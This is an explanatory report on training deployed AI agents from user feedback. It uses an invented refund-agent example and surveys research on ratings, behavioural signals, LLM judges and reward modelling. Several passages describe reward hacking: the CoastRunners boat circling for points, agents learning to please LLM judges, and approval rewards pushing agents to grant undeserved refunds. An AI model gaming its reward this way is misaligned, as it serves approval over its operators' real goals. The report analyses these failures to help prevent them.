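# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on deployed AI agents, and whether it improves their decisions

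## How a deployed agent learns from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but can't write a formula for it. Its best-known use is on language models before release, where it helps turn programs that continue text into assistants that follow instructions. Some companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor, have continued this training after release, using the reactions of real users. Many of the systems now in use are agents, which take actions as well as produce text, so a change in their behaviour can affect who gets money or which files are deleted.

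### Agents, trajectories and policies

An agent is a language model that completes a task by taking several steps with tools, such as searching, editing files or issuing a refund. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security problems, similarly distinguishes agents from single-turn models, which neither have persistent goals nor act directly on outside systems.

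Suppose a customer-support agent decides refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the delivery record, checks the company's rules, approves or declines the refund, and writes a reply. The full record of that task (the request, the agent's steps, the tool results and the final outcome) is called a trajectory.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets out the standard mathematical treatment, in which a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, so the same request need not always lead to the same step. A language model's policy is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but its instructions and any stored memory also shape it. A model with the same weights can behave quite differently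 under different instructions. In this report, "company policy" means a company's written rules on who gets a refund, and "policy" alone means the agent's own rule.

### Classic RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a number called the reward. Nobody had a reward for a simulated robot's backflip. A person couldn't score every attempt, because a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a neural network to predict their choices. The robot then practised with those predictions as its reward. It learned to do backflips one after another with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

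Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow many kinds of instructions, producing InstructGPT. Both teams worked in three steps.

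1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one or ranks them all. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons over marks because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.
2. Fit a reward model. Developers train a separate model on past feedback to predict how a person would rate a new answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
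3. Train the policy against the reward model. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers, which is what makes the method affordable. For InstructGPT, people ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the third step ran on some 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

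The reward model used in the third step is an approximation, so training only to raise its score will lead to answers that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which is usually a version that has already learned from human-written examples. This is called the "KL penalty" because the distance is measured with a statistical quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, the training program compares how likely the trained model and the starting model were to write it. An answer equally likely under both adds no penalty, while one that the trained model now writes often and the starting model would almost never have written adds a large penalty. The developers choose how much weight the penalty has relative to the reward.

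According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still treats the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

It is less clear how much protection comes from penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a "gold" reward model stood in for true human judgement, while the policy trained against an imperfect copy of it. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier. But at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the training sooner. This result may depend on the training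 settings, a caveat given in the paper. Still, it is consistent with how the penalty works, since the penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't measure whether it is moving in the right direction.

The procedure worked well in its original setting. The hired raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Because these preferences might only show that the model had learned to please, Ouyang and colleagues' result on made-up information is stronger evidence. On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. These results all come from tests of single written replies, not of agents.

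### What release changes

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as training a model, releasing it in fixed form and discarding the experience it then accumulates. A company that wants to use that experience can in theory keep the three steps, but it would carry them out under different conditions.

Feedback on a deployed agent comes from its users rather than from hired raters. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These raters had no stake in the requests they judged, but they had to guess what the writer of each request had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have guessed wrong. Users know what they wanted, but nobody has screened or instructed them, and they have aims of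 their own, as a customer does when rating a decision about their own refund.

Dong and colleagues point out that in real use, agents receive feedback as error messages, descriptions of what happened and remarks in plain language, and rarely as a numerical reward. A person or another system must turn this feedback into a training signal.

Feedback is also harder to learn from when an agent takes many steps. When InstructGPT was in training, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score from the reward model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision problem of length one, with everything relevant in the prompt. An agent makes a series of decisions and sees only part of the situation at each of them. Its actions fetch new information or alter the world, which changes what it faces next. A single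 verdict at the end therefore gives little information about where things went wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by asking which step in a 50-step trajectory caused a failure. The refund agent might get a thumbs-down because it misread the delivery record near the start, or because it read everything correctly but wrote a curt reply, and the customer sees only the reply and gives the same rating in both cases.

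Results also arrive late. A customer can rate the conversation at once, but the company may not learn that a decision was wrong until a parcel is returned or a dispute with the bank arises weeks later. By then it may have replaced the version of the agent that made the decision. Delay can also have a benefit. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor's users mostly respond to a suggested edit within an hour. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but better, because the user will be judging a complete outcome.

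Finally, each update changes the data for the next one. Chi and colleagues distinguish offline RLHF, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which keeps gathering comparisons of the current policy's answers. On-policy data comes from the same version of the agent that is being trained. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues show why such data matters. In one set, a program stood in for the human raters and preferred whichever clip earned the higher true reward. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later behaved in ways the comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The team concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

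So a live loop has an advantage over a fixed dataset, and Dong and colleagues expect the advantage to compound because a better model produces better trajectories, from which the next model learns more. Their method, which draws lessons from text and needs no reward, produced gains over successive rounds. However, they tested it on two small text-based puzzle games, which involve no people who might change their behavior to benefit from an updated model. A refund agent that becomes more lenient may attract different requests as people hear that it grants refunds more easily. The next update would then learn from users whom the previous update helped to attract.

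### Two meanings of "RLHF"

Some companies that say their agent learns from feedback do not change the model's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that the term RLHF is used informally for several overlapping approaches. Some train the model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. Others leave the weights unchanged. Weights & Biases' *Training AI agents with human feedback*, a software vendor's guide, describes an assistant that uses the wrong date to calculate quarterly returns. An expert types a correction, the system stores it, and three weeks later the assistant answers the same question correctly. The vendor calls this "Agent Learning from Human Feedback" and distinguishes it from RLHF.

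Strictly, RLHF means changing a model's weights based on human feedback. Loosely, it means any change that feedback drives, including a new line in the agent's instructions or a new entry in its memory. This report covers both because both alter the agent's policy and can go wrong by following the feedback too closely. It uses "RLHF" alone for the strict sense and "feedback loop" for both.

### Target, proxy and reward hacking

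The target is what the operator wants the agent's decisions to achieve. Operators can seldom measure it directly at scale, so they use a proxy, a measurable substitute such as a thumbs-up. The reward is the number that training increases, and developers usually build it from one or more proxies. Reward hacking means obtaining reward in a way that does not serve the target. It requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward.

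OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting objects along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three of these objects, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

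Anyone watching the boat could see the failure, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. That remedy is less reassuring for a deployed agent, because human feedback is now the proxy the agent is trained on, and the people giving it may see only the last message of a long trajectory.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. When every randomised policy is possible, two different reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives an agent no guidance. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the choice of policies is narrow enough. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that careful design will make a proxy unhackable, but it does not predict that any particular proxy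 will fail. The operator still has to find out how a given proxy behaves with a given agent.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week. Under company policy, 6,000 of these deserve a refund and 4,000 do not. The target is the correct decision, which means refunding the customers who deserve it and refusing the rest. The proxy is the customer's thumbs-up.

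A customer's thumbs-up is a reasonable proxy to start with, because it is easy to collect and comes from the person who knows most about what went wrong with the order. A customer whom the agent wrongly refused has every reason to withhold a thumbs-up, but a customer it rightly refused may withhold one too. If the company updates the agent on a month of these ratings and the share of thumbs-up rises, the increase may not mean that the agent's decisions have improved.

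## Choosing what to measure about a decision

Before a company can train its refund agent on experience, it has to decide what counts as evidence of a good decision. It can ask the customer for a rating, watch what the customer does next, read the customer's corrections, wait to see the consequences, or pay someone qualified to check the decision. These signals compare roughly as follows for the refund agent.

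| Signal | Who judges | What they can see | How often and how soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction | The customer | The decision and the reply | At once, but from few customers | Whether the customer deserved the refund; mistakes in earlier steps |
| Behaviour | The company, which interprets what the customer does | Clicks, repeated requests, an abandoned chat | Within minutes or days, for most requests | The customer's reason |
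| Correction in words | The customer | The decision, the reply and what really happened to the order | In the next message, mostly from unhappy customers | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
| Outcome | A warehouse, a bank or a database check | The result, without the steps that led to it | Days or weeks later, for some requests | Wrong decisions that nobody disputes |
| Expert audit | A trained reviewer | The whole trajectory and the company policy | After some days, for a small sample | Facts that never entered the record |

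### Ratings and reactions

A thumbs-up, or an emoji such as the Love reaction that Meta has used, needs little interpretation, but most users never give one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found that a sample of 372 developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024) reported that early customers of a business assistant at Adobe rated about 24% of interactions, but about 30% of that feedback came from a single user.

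Users can only rate what they notice. An early version of the Adobe assistant had an error rate above 50%, but in surveys and feedback sessions its users seemed to notice far fewer errors. Maharaj and colleagues therefore ranked errors by their effect on the user. They put answers that look right but are wrong in the most serious class, above answers that are visibly broken. Thumbs-up ratings are worst at catching these errors, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to mark it down.

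*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) reports a small physics-teaching experiment that compared ratings with correctness. Students rated a language model's feedback on their solutions, and two human raters checked the physics. In 36 ratings for one problem, students scored correct feedback 4.3 out of 5 for correctness on average and incorrect feedback 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine incorrect cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, just two students mentioned errors in their written comments, although the raters found errors in 13 of the 64 pieces of feedback across the study.

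### Behaviour

Behaviour is more plentiful, because users produce it as they work. It can also arrive quickly, as it does at Cursor, but it is hard to interpret.

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. They found that 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, and 55.9% where developer and agent both contributed. Rewarding an agent for code that users keep would therefore favour the vibe-coding sessions. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines in those sessions, about three times the rate in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues note that users may keep more code because it suits them better or because they check it less.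 The sessions may also have involved different tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

The user's final edited version carries more information than the fact that they kept something. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on this idea for code completion at Tencent, a simpler job than an agent's. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the developer moves on, and treats whatever code is then between them as the right answer. Training on these answers raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that users are accountable for the result and will therefore correct mistakes. This is plausible for a developer, who has to deal with any bug left in the code, but it fails for a customer who has received a refund by mistake and would rather leave the decision as it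 is.

Repeated questions and abandoned tasks are even harder to interpret. Someone who asks again may have received a bad answer or thought of a better question. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system for advice on what to buy. In 49, the user sent no relevant later message. In the other 18, nobody reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but it is unclear from the record whether that person dropped the trip. The paper does not treat this as a conversion rate of 0%, because users could have bought something after the conversation ended.

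### Corrections in words

A written complaint gives a company something to fix when it identifies the problem, such as a kettle that arrived broken rather than late. The usual way to find such remarks in an agent's logs is to prompt a language model to look for them. When Nam and colleagues had a model classify the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, it found a signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. Baumann and colleagues used a broader definition of objection and found a much higher rate among users of coding agents, who interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions analysed.

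When users' follow-up messages express a judgment, it is usually negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. A feedback loop that relies on such remarks will therefore collect far more evidence of what annoyed people than of what worked.

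Researchers disagree about whether the content of these remarks helps a model improve. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 chatbot conversations, then labelled larger samples automatically. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or starting from scratch. On conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, a reward model rated the version written with the criticism higher 48% of the time when it was given the criticism too, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. Models trained on the rewritten answers did better in most comparisons on a test of short questions but worse in every comparison on a test of longer, harder ones.

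Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, fault the way studies of user feedback score their results. They planted errors in model answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then compared revisions made with and without simulated feedback, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of real feedback. With real feedback, the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. Among the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the issue, an LLM judge that had not seen the feedback preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

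That would explain some of the earlier disappointment, but the figures for real conversations are unreliable. Another LLM judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the planted errors, kappa was 0.81, so those results are more reliable. They point in the same direction, with the larger model's resolution rate rising from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. This suggests that corrections contain usable information, at least when they are accurate, but a company that tests their value with an LLM judge may miss it.

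Even an accurate correction may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter the real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a preference. Training a model on this remark would make it favor vegan recipes for everyone else too.

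### Outcomes

Whether the right entry is in the database doesn't depend on how charming the agent's reply was. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, use this kind of signal in a banking test with simulated customers. When a conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with a correct state that the test's designers worked out beforehand, and the agent receives a one-bit verdict of right or wrong. For real deployments, Tablan and colleagues suggest using a customer's confirmation that the problem is solved, a later check passing, or a human reviewer's sign-off.

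Those counterparts are much less reliable than the test. A deployed refund agent has no answer key. The database can show that the company paid £40, but someone still has to judge whether it should have. A ticket that stays closed is ambiguous too, because the customer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Later events also reveal some mistakes more readily than others. Customers may dispute a charge with their bank if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but they have nothing to dispute if it wrongly grants one. If the company counted only disputes, the agent could improve its score by granting more refunds. The company might catch some undeserved refunds by inspecting returned parcels, but only where its policy requires a return.

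Maharaj and colleagues ultimately cared about whether users kept using the Adobe assistant and got more done, but those results came too slowly to guide development. They instead measured how correct the assistant's answers were, assuming that more correct answers would lead to better results later.

### Expert audit

The Adobe team measured correctness by having trained non-experts label large numbers of past interactions, with several people on each task. Engineers who knew the system analysed a sample of the errors to decide what to change. A refund auditor could likewise open the order record, read the company policy and follow each of the agent's steps. Audit is therefore the best available signal for catching an undeserved refund that pleased the customer and led to no complaint.

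Auditors still disagree, and they can judge only from what the record contains. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. When two researchers independently labelled the same 100 breakdowns, they agreed on the severity of the damage in 71% of cases and on the cause in 65%. Across the full set, an LLM judge could not determine the cause of about 27% of breakdowns from the log. Similarly, a refund auditor cannot inspect the kettle, which only the customer has seen.

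Audits are also small because they are expensive. If 85% of an agent's decisions are correct and an auditor checks 400 at random, the estimated accuracy will have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, even if the auditor makes no mistakes. That is precise enough to identify a bad agent, but not to detect a one-point improvement between weekly updates.

### Who responds, and what silence means

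People who give feedback differ from those who don't, sometimes by enough to make an average nearly meaningless. Adobe's users rated 10.7% of interactions positively and 13.1% negatively, and left the other 76.2% unrated. Among the rated interactions, 45% were positive. The true figure for all interactions could be anywhere from 11%, if users were satisfied with none of the unrated ones, to 87%, if they were satisfied with all of them. The ratings alone cannot narrow this range. Ratings also varied by client. In one organisation negative ratings outnumbered positive ones by almost eight to one, in another positive ratings led by two to one, and two organisations gave no ratings.

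Companies often decide what to measure by assumption. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric that a language model uses to grade contact-centre calls. A call passes on customer experience if the experience was positive or neutral and the customer showed no dissatisfaction at the end. This may be fair to whoever handled the call, since many satisfied customers say little. But if it were used as a training reward, it would also give full marks to calls where the customer quietly gave up.

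In coding logs, Tang and colleagues could see a resolution for only 9.3% of the breakdowns they found. They caution that users are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so some of the other 90.7% may also have been resolved. Some failures don't appear in the logs at all, and some kinds are missing more often than others. Developers tend to protest when an agent breaks an explicit instruction, but they may silently fix a minor coding error. An agent trained on their protests would get much more feedback about broken instructions than about small bugs.

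Sessions that leave no record would lower the average further. An LLM judge gave the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero, the mean would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

Some of the users who do respond want behavior that the operator does not. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that drew praise were attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, with the user encouraging it. Peng and colleagues found users who complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. They used a language model to identify about 572 of these complaints in a dataset of some 186,000 examples and corrected the labels. In tests where refusal was right, the resulting reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a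 version trained without the correction. On harmless requests, however, the correction reduced how often the model scored the helpful answer higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Refusals made up under 3% of replies in the chatbot logs that Liu and colleagues studied, and were no more common among replies that drew complaints, but a refund agent has to refuse requests routinely.

### Approval against correctness

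In the invented example, 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly requests deserve a refund. The current agent grants 5,100 of these and wrongly grants 600 of the other 4,000. It correctly refuses the remaining 3,400, so 85% of its decisions are correct. Suppose every customer gives a rating, which removes the problem of selective response. Customers approve 90% of grants and 20% of refusals, whether or not they deserved a refund. With 5,700 grants and 4,300 refusals, the agent receives 5,130 + 860 = 5,990 thumbs-ups, an approval rate of 59.9%.

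The same calculation gives these results for other agents, all with invented figures:

| Agent | Refunds granted | Correct decisions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 5,700 | 85% | 59.9% |
| Perfect agent | 6,000 | 100% | 62% |
| Grants 6,000 requests at random | 6,000 | 52% | 62% |
| Grants everything | 10,000 | 60% | 90% |

The agent that grants everything, and so makes no useful decisions, gets much higher approval than both the current agent and the perfect one, and the random agent gets the same approval as the perfect one. A company that compared only the current agent with the perfect one would miss this. It would find that approval ranks those two correctly, and might adopt it as a reward.

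In this example, approval depends only on the share of requests granted, *g*, and equals 0.2 + 0.7*g*. The perfect agent outscores the current one only because it grants 300 more refunds. Each refusal that training turns into a grant adds 0.7 of a thumbs-up on average, whether or not the customer deserved the refund.

Real customers probably care more about fairness. Someone who dropped the kettle might accept a polite refusal more readily than someone who received it broken. Approval would then depend partly on whether the decision was correct, but not enough to rank the agents correctly. The perfect agent and the one that grants every refund treat deserving customers identically, so the second gets more approval whenever undeserving customers approve of a refund more often than a refusal.

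### Tests to run before adopting a signal

The easiest way to test a measure is to calculate what useless agents would score on it, such as ones that grant every refund, refuse every refund or choose at random. If any of them outscores a competent agent, the company should expect training to move its agent towards that behaviour. The calculation needs only past rates of customer approval for each type of decision, although customers might react differently once an agent behaved that way.

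The company should also find out who gives no feedback. It can count how many decisions receive the signal, broken down by grants and refusals and by customer, and check whether a few people supply most of it. Then it can audit a random sample of the decisions that received none. If the signal is supposed to predict a later event, such as a bank dispute, the company can check whether it did so for decisions made several months ago.

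If a language model extracts the signal from conversations, people need to check its output. In Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. Newer models may do better, but the company has to measure their accuracy on its own logs.

The most important thing to measure is whether the signal predicts audited correctness within each type of decision, because an overall comparison can be badly misleading. In the refund example, customers approve 90% of grants and 20% of refusals, whether or not the decision was correct, so a thumbs-up is no evidence of correctness within either type. Overall, however, they approve 62% of correct decisions and 48% of wrong ones, only because grants make up a larger share of the correct decisions than of the wrong ones. The overall comparison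 therefore makes a thumbs-up look like moderately good evidence that the agent was right.

This test needs a lot of data because wrong grants with ratings may be rare. The current agent makes 600 wrong grants a week, and if customers rated about 2% of conversations, as the Google developers did, only about 12 of those grants would have a rating. The company would do better to spend a couple of months auditing rated decisions specifically than to rely on a general random sample, which may contain too few of them. If approval is unrelated to correctness within grants and within refusals, the company can still use it to compare the wording of two replies that announce the same decision, but it needs another signal for the decision itself.

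## Turning feedback into a training signal

Most training methods need a number, called a reward, for each thing the agent did. The refund company has to derive these rewards from thumbs-ups, written complaints and a few hundred audits. Every way of doing this relies on assumptions about the people who gave the feedback, and errors in those assumptions affect what the agent learns.

### Reward models for ratings and comparisons

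The simplest reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. It takes in a trajectory and puts out a probability *p*. Developers adjust its weights to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

- loss = −ln *p* when the customer gave a thumbs-up
- loss = −ln(1 − *p*) when the customer gave a thumbs-down

If a model predicts 0.9, its loss is 0.11 for a thumbs-up and 2.30 for a thumbs-down, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Over many ratings, the average loss is lowest when *p* equals the true share of thumbs-ups among cases that the model can't tell apart. In the refund example, a perfectly fitted model would predict the customers' approval rates, 0.9 for every grant and 0.2 for every refusal, whether or not the customer deserved a refund.

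The formula leaves out unrated decisions, so the model picks up any bias in who responds. It also treats a thumbs-up as meaning the same thing from everyone. If one group of customers rates harshly, the model will learn to give low scores to the kinds of requests that group tends to make, even when the agent handles them well.

For comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score and assumes that a person who compares an answer scoring *s* with one scoring *t* will prefer the first with probability

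1 / (1 + e^(*t* − *s*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The loss is again −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Because these probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, a score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes nothing.

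The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score that all raters share. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. If half the raters want short replies and half want long ones, the model gives short and long replies the same score, which hides the disagreement between raters.

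Comparisons work well with hired raters but badly with customers, because the company can't both grant and refuse a refund for the same kettle, then ask which outcome the customer preferred. An auditor could compare two trajectories for one request if the company ran the agent twice on a copy of its systems.

### Judges with a written rubric

A company can prompt an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria, instead of fitting a reward model. The reward is typically a weighted sum, *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …, where each *c* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not, and the company chooses the weights. A refund rubric might give 0.3 for reading the delivery record, 0.5 for applying the right rule and 0.2 for explaining the decision. An agent that applied the wrong rule but did the rest would still earn 0.5. If the company finds this too generous, it can set the reward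 to zero whenever the agent applies the wrong rule. The rubric must list everything that matters, and the judge must be able to check each item from the record.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) publishes the rubric for a system that trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The judge receives the agent's last action and the user reply or tool result that followed. It scores the action 1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if the tool returns a result without an error. The score is −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, and 0 if the evidence is ambiguous. The system can score an action several times and take the majority vote, which reduces random errors.

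Taking more votes wouldn't reduce the errors that matter most for refunds, because every vote follows the same rubric. Under that rubric, an agent that gives an undeserved refund gets a 1 if the customer thanks it or if the payment tool sends the money without an error. An agent that correctly refuses a refund gets a −1 if the customer disputes the decision. More votes would make these scores more consistent but still wrong. Agents can also learn to write in ways that the judge scores highly.

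Reducing a remark to a number also discards most of its content. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that criticism of a correct but redundant answer and criticism of a compact answer full of typos might both become 0.8. Instead of converting remarks to scores, they train a model on answers paired with the remarks they received, then ask it for an answer that would receive praise. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat standard methods that use numerical rewards.

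But keeping the customer's words doesn't remove the customer's bias. In this method, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it draws the requested remark. Suppose the refund agent grants an undeserving request 15% of the time, its current average, and the company asks it for decisions that customers would approve. If the chance of approval is 90% for a grant and 20% for a refusal, the grant's weight is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 and the refusal's is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, so the agent would now grant the request 44% of the time.

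### Which step earned the result

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps led to the result. With one reward at the end, every step in the trajectory gets the same credit. If the refund agent read the wrong order, noticed the mistake, and then made the right decision, training reinforces the misreading too. These errors average out over enough trajectories, because useful steps appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones, but this takes a lot of data. The advantage of a single final reward is that the company only has to recognise a good result, without specifying how the agent should reach it.

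Step-by-step rewards give faster guidance, but someone has to know what a good step looks like. Rewarding an agent each time it checks the delivery record would teach it to check repeatedly. Wang and colleagues keep the final result as part of the reward by adding it to the judge's score for each step. After 250 rounds of training, an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems scored 0.25 with both rewards and 0.19 with the final result alone. For an agent that operated a computer screen, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31, measured on tasks from its own training set. The mathematics test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so the gain of 0.06 amounts to about two questions.

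### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 is weak evidence that an attempt was good if the task was so easy that any attempt would have earned it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, corrects for this by having the agent attempt the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

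Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first and fourth attempts more likely, and every token in the other two less likely. If only one of the four attempts succeeds, it gets +1.73 and the failures get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group. In Wang and colleagues' larger experiments, a limit stops each update from raising a token's probability by much more than 28% or lowering it by much more than 20%.

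GRPO adjusts for difficulty, but not for a bad reward. If the customer didn't deserve a refund, and the two attempts that scored 1 were the ones that granted it, the same calculation trains the agent to grant undeserved refunds.

A deployed agent also makes only one attempt per request, so there are no other attempts to compare it with. In live use, OpenClaw-RL therefore uses the judge's score directly as the advantage. This score is no longer adjusted for difficulty, so an easy request that the agent always handles well keeps producing an advantage of +1. A company could run extra attempts on a copy of its systems, but no customer would react to them, so a reward model would have to supply the missing reactions.

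### From a reply to word-by-word guidance

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. The teacher is usually a larger model, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in both roles. Only the teacher receives the user's next message.

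1. The model writes an answer and the user replies.
2. The program adds that reply to the original prompt, with an instruction to use it as guidance.
3. For each token of the original answer, the program calculates how likely the model would have been to write it with the reply in view and without it.
4. The token's advantage is ln(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it). Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

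In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, the words after "YES" become unlikely. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage would be ln 0.25, or about −1.39. Training would then discourage that word but not the "YES" before it. In the cases the researchers examined, the advantages stayed close to zero when the user's next message was about something else.

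They trained four small models on about 14,000 chatbot conversations, selected because they contained complaints, corrections or similar signals. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, but gained only 1.4 points when trained on a random sample of conversations. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a test of hard mathematics and coding questions. The data was off-policy, because other models had written the answers in the conversations, and no agents were involved. In separate tests with simulated users, the method learned a user's preferred style within 50 interactions, well enough to beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons. However, the same model simulated the user and judged the results.

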